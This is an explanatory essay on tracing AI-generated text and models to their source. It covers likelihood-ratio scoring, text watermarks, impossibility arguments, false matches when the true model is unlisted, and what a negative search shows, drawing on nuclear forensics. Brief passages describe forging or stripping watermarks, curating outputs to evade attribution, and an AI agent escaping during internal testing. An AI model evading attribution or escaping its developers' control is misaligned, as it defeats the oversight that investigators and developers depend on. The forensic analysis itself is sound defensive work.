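The author of a phishing email is not available for further questions. Investigators can still run the email through candidate models. At each position, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product of the probabilities for the tokens that actually appear is the probability of the whole text. For two candidates A and B, and a text of T tokens y₁, …, y_T written in response to a prompt x, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

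ln LR = Σₙ [ln p_A(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) − ln p_B(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)].

The log of the likelihood ratio between models A and B equals the number of tokens, T, times the average difference in log-probability per token, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). If the average difference is 0.05 nats, A gives a typical token about 5% more probability than B does. After 200 tokens the total is 10 nats, and the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1 in favour of A. If the average difference is only 0.001 nats, the total after 200 tokens is 0.2 nats and the ratio is about 1.2 to 1, which is hardly evidence. At that rate, an investigator would need 10,000 tokens to reach 22,000 to 1.

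Individual texts vary around such averages. For two similar models, the variance of the total is roughly twice its expected value. By this approximation, the wrong model will fit a 200-token text better about 1% of the time if the expected difference is 0.05 nats a token, and about 38% of the time if it is 0.001 nats. Even a very high ratio is evidence for A only relative to B, and an untested third model might fit better than either.

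The calculation requires each candidate model's token probabilities. Anyone can compute them for a model with open weights. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Cohere and Google provide them for at least some of their closed models, while Anthropic does not provide them for Claude. If the provider does not supply them, an investigator can estimate them by asking the model to continue the text many times from each position. In the paper's tests, 1,000 samples per position usually worked almost as well as the exact probabilities. For a 200-token text, that means 200,000 requests, which the provider might well notice.

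Ideally, investigators would also know the prompt. A model told to imitate a small-town newspaper will choose words that are improbable without that instruction. Leaving out the prompt tends to lower every candidate's score, including the true source's, and may lower some more than others. The operator's temperature setting matters for the same reason. Investigators who lack this information can try a range of plausible prompts and settings and check whether the same candidate consistently scores highest.

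Radvand and colleagues tested the comparison on four open models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen. They gave each model the first 30 tokens of a news or encyclopedia article, had it write a 300-token version, and attributed the result to the model that assigned it the highest probability. The test wrongly credited each model with no more than 2% of the texts written by the other three. It missed at most 4% of a model's own texts, except for Llama 3, where it missed 14% in one set of articles and 10% in the other. These are good results for short passages, but the models had the true prompt when they scored the texts. Radvand and colleagues included two Llama models to make the task harder, and they link Llama 3's misses to the similarity between the two. The experiments did not include two fine-tuned versions of the same model.

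When investigators have one suspect model and no list of rivals, they can use Radvand and colleagues' second test. It compares the text's average surprisal under the model (−ln p per token, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token) with the average expected if the model had generated the text. The two should be close if the model did generate it. With the threshold set so that at most 1% of human texts were wrongly attributed to the model, the test recognised between 72% and 100% of the model's own texts, depending on the model and the type of writing. The other texts all had human authors, so the results are little evidence of how often the test would attribute one model's writing to another.

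Editing also complicates these methods. Under a strict top-p cutoff, a model never produces some tokens, so a single such token would in theory rule the model out. But a person may have changed one word, so an investigator should not let a few impossible tokens outweigh hundreds of well-predicted ones without good reason to think the text is unedited.

### Watermarks in text

A provider can make attribution much easier by marking its model's output in advance. In a well-known scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which Radvand and colleagues summarise, a rule divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and the provider makes green tokens slightly more probable. Readers notice nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green and g of the T tokens in a text are green, the test statistic is

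z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text. With T = 200, γ = 0.5 and g = 130, the expected number is 100, the standard deviation is about 7.07, and z is 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high. That makes the score strong evidence when testing a single suspicious letter, but a search through a million unmarked social media posts would produce around 11 false matches. The formula also treats every token as separate evidence, so a text that repeats one phrase can get a misleadingly high score.

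A positive result points to whoever holds the key, usually a provider. It does not identify a checkpoint if the provider uses the same key for several. Cebrian and colleagues add that an adversary who learns the key or the method may be able to forge the mark and falsely implicate somebody else's model.

A missing watermark shows little, mainly because most text never had one. Providers have commercial reasons not to adopt watermarks. Radvand and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT partly out of fear of losing users, after about 30% of respondents to an internal survey said they would use the product less if a rival had no watermark. People who run open models on their own computers can skip the watermarking step. Rewriting may remove a watermark, and an investigator without the key cannot check for one. The absence of a watermark would be evidence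 that a text did not come from a particular provider only if that provider watermarked all its output, its detector worked reliably on texts of that length, and nobody had rewritten the text.

### The argument that attribution is impossible

Cebrian and colleagues argue that the difficulty goes deeper than missing keys and prompts. Their proofs use a kind of game that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. An investigator receives an endless series of texts from an unknown model and names a candidate model after each one. The series includes every text the model can produce at least once, in an order chosen by an opponent. The investigator wins if, after some point, every guess is correct. A class of models is identifiable if some strategy wins for every model in the class and every possible order.

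In the first of the game's four versions, the list of candidates is infinite, and a model is a set of possible texts, without probabilities. Suppose that model 1 can write only "x", model 2 can write "x" and "xx", and so on, while one further model can write any number of x's. If the longest text so far has 50 letters, both model 50 and the unlimited model fit. An investigator who always names the smallest model that fits will never settle on an answer if the true model is the unlimited one, and one who at some point switches to the unlimited model for good will be wrong if the true model has a limit, so no strategy wins in every case. Cebrian and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could create a similar series of models, since someone could train a model to produce exactly the texts in any finite set.

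The second version also has infinitely many candidates, but each model assigns a probability to every text. It includes the first version as a special case, so identification can fail here too. If the list of candidates is finite and there are no probabilities, the investigator can eventually identify the model. Each model has a finite set of telltale texts that rule out every narrower model on the list, and all of these texts eventually appear.

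The fourth version, with a finite list of models and with probabilities, is closest to an investigation with a handful of suspects. Cebrian and colleagues show that it can fail with only two. Both of their models can write any number of x's, and they differ only in how often they write each length:

- The first gives a text of n letters the probability 1/2ⁿ − 1/2ⁿ⁺² if n is odd and 1/2ⁿ + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ if n is even.
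- The second gives it 1/2ⁿ + 1/2ⁿ⁺² if n is odd and 1/2ⁿ − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ if n is even.

An opponent can present the texts in order of length, "x", "xx", "xxx" and so on, whichever model is the source. The investigator sees the same series either way and so cannot tell from it which model produced the texts.

They then estimate how many candidates an investigator might face. If C is the number of closed models, O the number of open ones and D the number of available datasets, and if people fine-tune each open model on at most one dataset, there are

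N = C + O(1 + D)

possible models. This is the count mentioned earlier, which passed 30,000 by 2025 and doubled about every half year. Allowing two datasets per model raises it to about a million, with a doubling time of 0.36 years, and allowing three raises it to nearly ten million. Cebrian and colleagues conclude that exhaustive attribution is infeasible in practice and recommend building in traceability beforehand.

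### How far the argument reaches

The proof for two models ignores how often each text appears. If these models wrote texts in the ordinary way, they would be easy to tell apart, because half of the first model's texts have an odd number of letters, compared with five-sixths of the second's. In 100 texts from one model, an investigator would expect about 50 with an odd number of letters if the first model wrote them and about 83 if the second did. Random variation would rarely hide a difference that large.

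This undermines one of their broader claims. They argue that unlimited data is the most favourable setting for an investigator, so failure there implies failure with real, limited evidence. But the investigator in the game doesn't get the frequencies that ordinary evidence contains, so a few hundred normally sampled tokens can be more informative than an infinite list in an order chosen by an opponent.

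Radvand and colleagues analyse the ordinary case, in which a model samples each token from its own probabilities. They assume that the candidates differ by an average of at least ε₁ nats per token over the text. Under this assumption and a technical condition on very small probabilities, they prove that false and missed attributions both become exponentially rarer as the text gets longer. The two groups' theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how the investigator gets the evidence. Normal sampling is the more realistic starting point for most forensic work.

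An exponential decline can still be slow. One term in Radvand and colleagues' bound on the error rate is

2 exp[−N(ε₁/2)² / (c₁ ln K)²],

where N is now the length of the text, K is the size of the vocabulary and c₁ is about 8.2. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a difference of 0.05 nats, this term does not fall to 1% until the text is about 75 million tokens long. The bound covers the worst case, and the experiments with 300-token texts went far better than it requires. The guarantee itself is therefore of little use to an expert witness with a one-page letter, who would have to rely on error rates measured in realistic tests.

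There is also a proven lower limit on attribution error. In the simple case where a model draws its tokens independently, the rates of false and missed attributions for any test must add up to at least ½e^(−ND), where N is the number of tokens and D is the average difference between the two models in nats per token. The limit is most severe for closely related models, because their D is small. For D = 0.001 and 200 tokens, the sum is at least 41%, and reducing it to 1% would require at least 3,900 tokens.

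The number of candidate models is a smaller problem than their similarity. An investigator who needs only the model family does not have to distinguish among each model's variants. Radvand and colleagues point out that multiplying the number of candidates by a given factor adds only a fixed amount to the length of text required. Each doubling requires about 0.69 more nats of evidence, which is about 14 more tokens if the true source beats every rival by 0.05 nats per token, or about 690 if the margin is 0.001. But new fine-tuned models fill in the gaps between existing ones, so the closest rival to the true source keeps getting closer.

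Computing power is not the main obstacle either, at least for a single case. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that scoring one text of 100,000 tokens against every known model would take the Frontier supercomputer 1.3 seconds under optimistic assumptions. Scoring 10,000 such texts a day would take 3.6 hours. For all the text that American users generate in one year, they estimate 200 years, but no criminal investigation needs to check that much. These estimates assume that the investigator can run every known model, including closed ones.

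The opponent in Gold's game has a counterpart in real cases. Someone running a disinformation campaign may generate a hundred versions of a post and publish the one that sounds least like a machine, or mix the output of several models and rewrite the result by hand. The published texts are then not an ordinary sample from any model, so the likelihood ratios and Radvand and colleagues' error bounds do not apply without adjustment. Investigators have an advantage with a running service because they can draw the samples themselves.

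## False identifications when the true source is missing from the collection

In DistDNA's main test, the true source was always among the candidates. In a real case, the true source may be a private fine-tune or an unreleased model that nobody has added to the reference collection. Any match the tool reports will then be wrong. Before relying on a match, investigators need to know how often a tool reports one when the true source is missing from the collection.

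### Why a closed-set tool always names someone

A closed-set tool cannot reject its best candidate, however badly that candidate fits. Even a large lead over the other candidates does not show that the best one fits well.

Suppose a suspect model answers 30 multiple-choice questions. For each answer it gives, listed model A would have chosen the same option 10% of the time and listed model B 5% of the time. The 30 answers together are therefore 2³⁰, or about a billion, times more probable under A than under B. If A and B are the only candidates, A looks almost certain to be the source. But if A's most likely option usually has a probability of 70%, A would be very unlikely to give 30 such rare answers, so the suspect is probably a third model.

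An open-set tool therefore also requires the best candidate's fit to pass a threshold. Researchers set this threshold by collecting new answers from the listed models and choosing a score that most of those answers pass. Hu and colleagues, for example, scored 192 new sets of answers from listed models and put the threshold at the 184th best score, to accept about 95% of such sets.

DistDNA's scores for listed and unlisted models overlap a great deal, probably because changing the temperature can shift a model's answers as much as changing the checkpoint does. Because of this overlap, no threshold can avoid both false rejections and false identifications. A threshold loose enough to accept a listed model under unusual settings will also accept many unlisted ones.

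### Tests with models left out

Hu and colleagues tested DistDNA on 30 checkpoints that they had not used to design its rejection rule. They divided the checkpoints into five groups of six and left out one group at a time, so that 24 were listed and six were not. They used RBF, the version of DistDNA that compares full sets of answers rather than averages. With a threshold on distance alone, set to accept 95% of answer sets from listed models, it wrongly attributed 83.50% of answer sets from unlisted models to a listed one.

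They then replaced the distance threshold with a "learned gate", a small classifier that also uses other clues, such as the best candidate's lead over the runner-up and whether different prompts point to the same candidate. To train it, they temporarily removed some models from the list and treated their answers as coming from unknown sources. At the same 95% target, the gate let through a false name for 52.17% of the answer sets from unlisted models. Of the sets from listed models, the gate rejected 3.79%, and the tool named the correct model for 86.35% and the wrong listed model for 9.86%.

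*CAPTA* reports much lower error rates. The method gives AI agents multiple-choice questions in place of a website's usual test for bots. The evaluation used 25 well-known models, with the unlisted ones chosen at random. With 20 models listed, five unlisted and a target of rejecting 5% of listed models, the method detected 89.9% of the unlisted models and correctly identified 94.7% of the listed ones. It misidentified about 10% of the unlisted models as listed ones, a fifth of DistDNA's rate.

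Wang and colleagues identify the model behind a coding agent from how it carries out six small programming tasks, for example whether it runs a test after its last edit. Their list contained 16 models, two from each of eight families. They used four other models to develop the rule for rejecting unlisted models and another four to test it. Across three coding programs, the method wrongly accepted between 11.67% (7 of 60) and 15.00% (9 of 60) of the samples from unlisted models and correctly named between 70.83% and 75.83% of those from listed ones. In a closed-set test with all 24 models on the list, it was right at least 91% of the time. The false-acceptance rates are based on few errors, and the unlisted samples all came from the same four models.

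Using more of the calibration data to train the rejection rule and less to set the threshold cut false acceptances to 2.50%, but the method then correctly identified the source of only 58.75% of the samples from listed models.

Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, use a different rule. Their method asks a service questions suited to its purpose and compares the answers with those of candidate models. Similarity scores run higher for some services than for others, so they do not set a fixed minimum. They accept the best candidate only if its score exceeds the runner-up's by at least τ:

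s₁ − s₂ ≥ τ.

Li and colleagues tested this on 12 target models, first with a pool of 12 candidates and then with 27, and removed the true model from the pool to simulate an unlisted source. Raising the gap τ generally made the method reject more unlisted models and made the names it accepted more reliable, but the method also rejected more correct names. They consider a gap of 0.01 or 0.0125 a good compromise for both pools.

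The same problem arises with images. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, trained a classifier to recognise the faint pixel patterns that image generators leave behind. They trained it on 17 of 27 generators, excluded the other ten, and repeated this with five random selections. The classifier rejected an image if its first choice did not score far enough above the others.

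Livne and colleagues report the share of images from listed generators that the classifier named correctly, averaged over every possible rate of falsely accepting images from unlisted ones. The average was 0.875, and it could not have exceeded about 0.958, because the classifier named only 95.8% of the listed generators' images correctly even when it could not reject any. Fine-tuned versions of listed generators were the hardest to reject because their images share the family's pixel patterns, and the classifier assigned them with high confidence to a listed model from the same family.

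### Why the rates differ

These rates depend heavily on how each group designed its test, so an investigator can't assume that an error rate from one setting will hold in another. Two of the groups also tested LLMmap, an earlier identification tool. It gave a false name to 53.00% of the answer sets from unlisted models in Hu and colleagues' test, and to between 90% and 100% in Wang and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that LLMmap was designed for direct questions to a model, while Wang and colleagues used it through coding software that adds its own instructions. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt LLMmap's rejection rule, whereas Hu and colleagues used the official one.

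Each listed model adds another chance of a false match. With a 1% target for false rejections, CAPTA wrongly matched 4.5% of unlisted models to a listed one when five models were listed, 9.0% with ten, 16.7% with 15 and 20.3% with 20. This is close to the growth expected if each listed model had the same independent chance of causing a false match. Under that assumption, 4.5% with five models would become about 9% with ten, 17% with 20 and 99% with 500. The last figure extrapolates far beyond the test, but it suggests that a large public collection would need a much stricter threshold than a list of 20.

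Results also depend on how closely the unlisted models resemble the listed ones. Livne and colleagues always listed 17 generators, yet their best random selection scored 0.918, well above the average of 0.875. They attribute the variation to which generators were left out. Similarity between models may also explain part of DistDNA's high error rate, since its main collection has many small, closely related open models, while CAPTA used well-known models from ten families.

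More evidence reduces false identifications if the models behave differently. CAPTA misidentified xAI's Grok 4.5 as Grok 4.6 in 6.0% of trials with ten questions, but in only 0.2% with 21. However, DistDNA made more false identifications with 80 answers from each suspect than CAPTA did with 30 questions. Hu and colleagues tested DistDNA on each model under many combinations of temperature and top-p, while CAPTA's test used each model's default temperature for both the reference and test answers. A real operator's settings are usually unknown, so DistDNA's test is more realistic in this respect.

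The choice of prompts probably made a difference too. DistDNA uses general instructions from a public dataset, while CAPTA searches for questions that models answer differently. Four models all chose the lion when asked which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa. When asked simply to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the giraffe, Claude Sonnet 5 usually the elephant, Gemini 3.7 Flash usually the zebra and Kimi K2.6 the lion. CAPTA also removes answer options that many models favour. In a test with seven models, such changes raised the average accuracy of a single question from 47.2% to 67.2%.

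Some of the better results may be too optimistic. CAPTA's makers used seven of the 25 models to design the questions and then chose the unlisted models at random from all 25, so some "unknown" models had probably been used in the design. Wang and colleagues developed their rejection rule on unlisted models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and GLM families and tested it on others from the same four families. Investigators will seldom have examples so similar to the unknown models that might turn up in a case.

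### How often a named match is right

An investigator with a match wants to know the probability that the name is correct. This depends on the tool's error rates and on the collection's coverage, c. DistDNA's rates at the 95% target give

P(name is right | tool gives a name) = 0.8635c / [0.9621c + 0.5217(1 − c)].

The numerator is the probability that the source is listed and the tool names it correctly. The denominator is the probability that the tool gives any name, correct or not. It gives one for 96.21% of answer sets from listed models and 52.17% of those from unlisted models.

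If the source is listed in half of 1,000 cases, the tool will correctly name about 432 of the 500 listed sources and misname about 49 more. It will also wrongly name a listed model for about 261 of the 500 unlisted sources. Overall, 58% of the 742 names it gives will be right.

The table shows how this figure changes with coverage and with a stricter gate.

| Target for accepting listed models | Listed: correctly named | Listed: rejected | Unlisted: falsely named | Names that are right at 90% coverage | At 50% | At 20% |
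|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86.35% | 3.79% | 52.17% | 85% | 58% | 28% |
| 90% | 84.81% | 7.29% | 35.50% | 88% | 66% | 36% |
| 80% | 79.63% | 15.50% | 18.25% | 92% | 77% | 51% |

At the 95% target and 20% coverage, most of the names the tool gives are wrong. About 90% are right if the source is certain to be on the list, as it may be when a provider checks its own hosted models, and all are wrong if the source is certain to be missing. The tool's output can look the same in every case, so investigators have to estimate coverage from other evidence.

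A stricter gate helps most when coverage is low. Moving from the 95% target to the 80% target raises the share of names that are correct from 28% to 51% at 20% coverage, but only from 85% to 92% at 90% coverage. However, the tool also correctly names somewhat fewer of the listed sources. The stricter gate is probably worthwhile if investigators plan to accuse someone, but they may prefer the looser one if they only want leads they can check in other ways.

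CAPTA's rates at its 5% target imply that about 99%, 90% and 70% of the names it gives would be correct at the same three levels of coverage, assuming that it never mistakes one listed model for another. Although CAPTA is the more accurate tool, about three in ten of its names would still be wrong if only a fifth of the sources were listed.

All the percentages in the table come from one small cohort. Hu and colleagues tested 600 answer sets from only 30 models, and we can learn little from repeated answers by the same model about how the tool would handle a new one. A few unusually similar checkpoints could have changed the rates considerably. The calculation also depends on the unlisted models in real cases being about as easy to reject as those in the test. If many unlisted models in real cases are fine-tunes of listed ones, the tool will probably name the wrong model more often.

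A listed model with hundreds of unlisted derivatives is likely to be falsely identified more often than one with no close relatives. Investigators should therefore be especially careful when a tool identifies a popular open model as the source, since the true source may be one of its many unlisted derivatives.

### Wrong developers and near misses

Some false identifications do much more harm than others. If a tool names an OpenAI model when the true source is from DeepSeek, investigators may accuse the wrong company and stop looking for the right one. If it names Grok 4.6 when the source is Grok 4.5, it still identifies the right developer, xAI, whose records could correct the mistake.

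Asking a model what it is can produce the more harmful kind of error, a false identification. Each of CAPTA's 25 models was asked ten times, and only 20 of the 250 answers named the exact model. DeepSeek V4 Flash identified itself as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini all ten times.

Matching tools seem more likely to confuse related models than unrelated ones. In Hu and colleagues' test on 86 commercial services, DistDNA made 68 errors in 516 trials, and in 63 of them it named another model from the right family. More than half of the errors were confusions between closely related versions of GLM, a Chinese model family. The true source was always in the collection, so the test does not show how often DistDNA would name the right family when the source is missing.

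In a small test, Li and colleagues ran two models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, each under six combinations of settings. Neither model was in the pool of 27 candidates, but their parent was. AdaptPrint ranked the parent first in eight of the 12 trials and among the top five in 11. If only exact matches counted, those eight results would be false identifications, although they would have given an investigator the correct lineage.

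A match with a related model can still lead to a false accusation if investigators assume that the original model's developer is responsible for the misused version. When someone fine-tunes Llama for fraud, a match with Llama correctly identifies where the weights came from, but it is not evidence that Meta took part. A match with Qwen could lead investigators to Alibaba when the source is one of the Nemotron models that Nvidia built on Qwen's weights. Hu and colleagues say that claims about theft, licence violations or ancestry need corroborating evidence and an appeal process.

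The headline error rates do not separate naming a relative of the true model from naming an unrelated one, so it is unclear how much of DistDNA's 52.17% consists of near misses. In Wang and colleagues' test, every unlisted model had two relatives on the list, so the results do not show what happens when a whole family is missing. To measure the risk of naming the wrong developer, researchers would have to leave out entire families. Li and colleagues in effect did this with their smaller pool, which had one model from each of 12 publishers, so removing the true model left no relatives.

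Rules based on the gap between the top two candidates can also fail when models belong to the same family. If two sibling models are the best matches, the gap between them may be too small for the tool to name either, even though both point to the same family. If only one sibling is listed, it may lead by enough for the tool to accept it as the exact source, even when the true source is an unlisted sibling. Investigators could instead measure the gap between the best candidate and the best one from any other family. If that gap is large but the gap between siblings is small, they can report the family without naming a checkpoint.

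Withholding an answer when the top two candidates are close reduces confusion between listed models. In another closed-set test of DistDNA, with 30 candidates, Hu and colleagues accepted only matches with a clear lead over the runner-up. When they kept 85.63% of the matches, 3.14% of those were wrong, and when they kept 49.38%, none were. An unlisted fine-tune could still be wrongly matched to a listed parent, because the parent may be far closer to it than any other candidate.

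## What a negative match establishes

When a search finds no match, people may conclude that the source is not a particular checkpoint, that it is not in the collection, or that a particular developer did not make it. A company under suspicion will usually want to claim the last of these, which is the hardest to support because the developer may have checkpoints missing from the collection.

### Three claims and their premises

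Investigators can say that the source is not checkpoint X only if their test would probably have detected X under the conditions of the case. A hash mismatch rules out only an exact copy of the file. An output test's error rate is known only for the kinds of settings and instructions that researchers tried, and a suspect service may use others. The reference data must also come from X itself. If a provider updates a hosted model without changing its name, answers stored under that name may come from the older version.

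Investigators can say that the source is not in the collection only if these conditions hold for every entry. A high average sensitivity can hide entries that the test often misses. Suppose a collection has 100 entries, each equally likely to be the source, and the test detects 90 of them 99% of the time and the other ten 59% of the time. Its average sensitivity is 95%. But if the source is in the collection and the test missed it, there is an 82% chance that it is one of the ten difficult entries. Investigators could test those ten again by another method.

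Investigators also need to know why the tool reported no match. Li and colleagues' AdaptPrint rejects its best candidate if the runner-up is too close. *DNA* (2026), a method for tracing AI-generated images, first looks for a model family and then for a model within it. Its "none" result means it could not assign the image to a single family. With either tool, a source that closely resembles two candidates could produce a "no match". Investigators should call such a result inconclusive.

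The best threshold for a negative match may differ from the best one for a positive match. In Hu and colleagues' test of DistDNA, a rejection at the 95% target was about 13 times as likely when the source was unlisted (47.83%) as when it was listed (3.79%). The stricter 80% target makes a named match more trustworthy, but the ratio there was only about five, so a rejection was weaker evidence that the source was unlisted.

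To conclude that a developer did not make the source model, investigators need all of this and an estimate of how likely the records would be to include the model if the developer had made it.

### How far a negative lowers the odds

Let D be the hypothesis that the developer made the source, and O the hypothesis that someone else did. Let C be the coverage under D, and s the test's sensitivity, the probability that it reports a match when the source is listed. Assume for now that unlisted models never match anything.

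If D is true, a negative can come about in two ways. The source may be in the collection but the test misses it, which has probability C(1 − s), or the source may not be in the collection, which has probability 1 − C. Together these give

P(no match | D) = C(1 − s) + (1 − C) = 1 − Cs.

If O is true, the test never reports a match with the developer's checkpoints, so P(no match | O) = 1. The likelihood ratio for D against O is therefore

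LR = 1 − Cs.

Investigators multiply the odds they gave D before the search by this ratio. The table starts from even odds, meaning D and O were equally probable.

| Coverage C | Ratio if s = 0.95 | Probability of D | Ratio if s = 1 | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 45% | 0.80 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 30% | 0.40 | 29% |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 9% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0 | 0% |

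At 60% coverage, replacing a good test with a perfect one lowers the probability by about one percentage point. No test can reduce the odds below 1 − C times their starting value, because it cannot detect a checkpoint that is missing from the registry. A second, independent test with the same sensitivity would lower the ratio only from 0.43 to 0.4015, whereas raising coverage from 0.6 to 0.8 would lower it to 0.24 and the probability to 19%.

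The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If an informant and some server records had already made D 80% probable, a ratio of 0.43 would lower that to 63%. A developer could then truthfully report that a search found no match and still be the most likely source.

A negative also shifts suspicion toward developers whose models the collection covers less completely. Suppose the only suspects are developers A and B, and investigators consider them equally likely. The collection covers A's models at 0.9 and B's at 0.2, and with s = 0.95 the search finds nothing. The ratios are 0.145 for A and 0.81 for B, so A's probability falls to 15% and B's rises to 85%. B becomes the main suspect because most of its models are missing from the collection, even though nothing in the evidence resembles them. If both had coverage of 0.6, the search would leave them at 50% each.

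*Forensic identification* (2012), a mathematical paper on searches for a culprit with a known trait, distinguishes the probability that the culprit is in a database from the probability that the culprit is a particular person in it. In the paper, a search that finds no matches ends the inquiry as far as the database is concerned. That is reasonable if the culprit certainly has the trait and the database records it correctly. A model's answers vary, so a negative search still leaves some probability that a listed model is the culprit.

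### Relatives and false matches

The formula so far assumes that an unlisted checkpoint matches nothing. In practice it may match a related checkpoint that is listed. Livne and colleagues' image classifier largely failed to reject Midjourney 6 when Midjourney 7 was on its list. Such a match is an error if the aim is to name the exact model, but it helps investigators who want to know whether a developer was involved.

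Let f be the probability that an unlisted checkpoint from the developer matches one of its listed checkpoints, and let g be the probability that another developer's model does so falsely. Then

LR = [C(1 − s) + (1 − C)(1 − f)] / (1 − g).

With C = 0.6, s = 0.95, f = 0.7 and g = 0.05, the numerator is 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15, and the ratio is 0.15 / 0.95, or about 0.16. A prior probability of 50% falls to 14%, compared with 30% when relatives never match. In that case, the collection would need coverage of about 89% to give an equally strong negative. A search can therefore exclude a family more firmly than its coverage of single checkpoints suggests.

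The value of f depends on how the developer's models descend from one another. If 75% of its unlisted checkpoints share starting weights with a listed one, and a test of weights detects 93% of such relationships, then f is about 0.7. For checkpoints trained from fresh starting weights, as with Meta's first Llama and Llama 2, the same test would find matches no more often than chance.

Brand names can also mislead, since an unlisted Nemotron model might match Qwen or Llama but none of Nvidia's own models. Before a search, investigators should decide whether "the developer made it" covers models the developer built on other companies' weights, and whether it covers other people's fine-tunes of the developer's open models.

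Police face a similar choice when they search a DNA database for relatives of an unknown culprit. *Forensic Identification* (2012), a paper on these familial searches, describes a threshold that a true relative would pass with a chosen probability. Everyone in the database who passes it is listed for further checks. A lower threshold includes more true relatives but also more strangers.

For models, a looser threshold likewise tends to raise both f and g, and a larger collection also raises g. A high g makes negatives rarer and each one weaker evidence, because an innocent developer would get a negative less often. With g at 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the ratio rises from 0.16 to 0.30 and the probability from 14% to 23%.

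All four values should come from tests that resemble the case. The value of 0.7 for f is only an illustration. To measure f, researchers would have to leave out single checkpoints from known families and count how often those checkpoints match a listed relative.

### Estimating coverage

Coverage is not simply the share of a developer's checkpoints that are in the collection, because some checkpoints are far more likely to be the source than others. If wᵢ is the probability that checkpoint i is the source, given that the developer made it, then

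C = Σ wᵢ, added up over the listed checkpoints.

A collection with only the last of Ai2's 267 checkpoints would contain 0.4% of them, but one like it might still have high coverage in a case about a commercial chatbot, since few companies would choose a half-trained version. Conversely, a collection with every model a developer has released would have coverage of only 0.6 if investigators thought there was a 40% chance that the misuse involved something unreleased.

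Investigators could check their estimate of coverage against solved cases. If logs or a confession later identified the source in ten cases, they could count how many of those sources were in the collection at the time of the search. Even if all ten were, the true coverage could be as low as about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. Solved cases probably also overstate coverage, because a case is harder to solve when its source is missing from the collection.

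Another method is to compare two collections, A and B, that different people compiled. If 150 of the 200 models in B are also in A, then A covers about 75% of the kinds of models that B's compilers could find. That figure overstates A's coverage of all models if both groups relied on public sources, since both collections would lack secret models.

Any such estimate must allow for the possibility that unlisted models are misused more often than listed ones. Someone planning a crime has reason to avoid a hosted service that keeps logs and to prefer a private fine-tune that no longer refuses criminal requests. If the collection's contents are public, a careful offender can check which models to avoid. A thief may take an intermediate checkpoint, and an agent that escapes during internal testing may run on a model no outsider has seen. New models are also missing until somebody adds them.

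If a fraction ℓ of the developer's checkpoints is in the collection, and each unlisted checkpoint is r times as likely to be the source as each listed one, then

C = ℓ / [ℓ + r(1 − ℓ)].

With 90% of checkpoints listed and r = 6, coverage is only 0.6. Under the simple formula with s = 0.95, a negative would then reduce a 50% probability to 30%, compared with 13% if all checkpoints were equally likely. However, r may be below 1 for everyday fraud, because many offenders probably use whatever model is popular and easy to reach, and those models are the most likely to be in a collection.

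When investigators can't settle on one value for C, they can give a range. If C lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and s is 0.95, a prior probability of 50% falls to between 38% and 13%. They can also try to raise C, though collecting everything is probably the wrong goal. The National Academies' *Assessing U.S. Nuclear Forensics*, a review of the American programme for tracing nuclear material, calls a comprehensive worldwide set of samples "impossible and unnecessary". It suggests that a better understanding of how materials are made could help analysts predict the characteristics of samples they don't have. For AI models, investigators could produce quantized versions of a known checkpoint themselves instead of waiting for someone to submit them.

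A record that investigators cannot access adds nothing to coverage in a particular case. The National Academies repeat a 2010 finding that some US agencies did not share their nuclear databases with one another. Officials told the reviewers several times that "the walls would come down" in an emergency. The reviewers call it a mistake to assume this unless agencies have set up and practised the procedures beforehand.

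### How states ask whether nuclear material is theirs

Nuclear investigators have dealt with incomplete reference collections for years. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), states reported 2,477 confirmed incidents of unauthorised activity involving nuclear or other radioactive material from 1993 to 2013, including 664 thefts or losses. When police seize such material, officials want to know whether it came from their own country.

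In *A Concept for National Nuclear Forensic Libraries*, Wacker and Curry (2010) propose that each participating country keep its own record of the material it holds or has made. In *Leveraging existing information for use in a National Nuclear Forensics Library (NNFL)*, Davydov, Dion and LaMont (2016) suggest that states can draw on existing registries, company records and the accounts they keep for international safeguards. States do not have to measure everything anew to build such a library. A country that only imports radioactive sources may need little more than a list of serial numbers.

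The IAEA's *Development of a National Nuclear Forensics Library* (2018) describes such a library as data together with experts who can interpret it. It gives "Is the material consistent with the State's holdings?" as one question investigators are likely to ask. To answer it, a laboratory measures the sample's physical form, chemical composition, impurities and isotopes (variants of an element that differ in mass). The experts then compare these measurements with an archived sample, with a computer model of what a given reactor would produce, or with data on a whole class of materials.

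The guidance allows four outcomes. If all the measured characteristics agree within the limits of uncertainty, the sample is consistent with known material. If only some agree, the two may share an origin or a production process. If none agree, a relationship is unlikely. If the measurements are inconclusive, no assessment is possible. An AI laboratory could adopt the same categories, and keeping "no match" separate from "inconclusive" would be useful.

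Even a clear negative shows only that the sample is unlikely to be related to known materials, which the IAEA defines as materials under domestic regulatory control with documented characteristics. That definition excludes material that a state never documented or had already lost track of. The IAEA also warns that a positive result, in which the sample is consistent with a state's holdings, does not necessarily indicate origin.

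An inconclusive query does not rule out any candidate. If a sample is so small that the measurement error is larger than the differences between materials, the expert may conclude that the state could have lost control of any material that fits within the error. Likewise, if a short text fits several of a developer's checkpoints about equally well, investigators should keep all of them on the list of possible sources.

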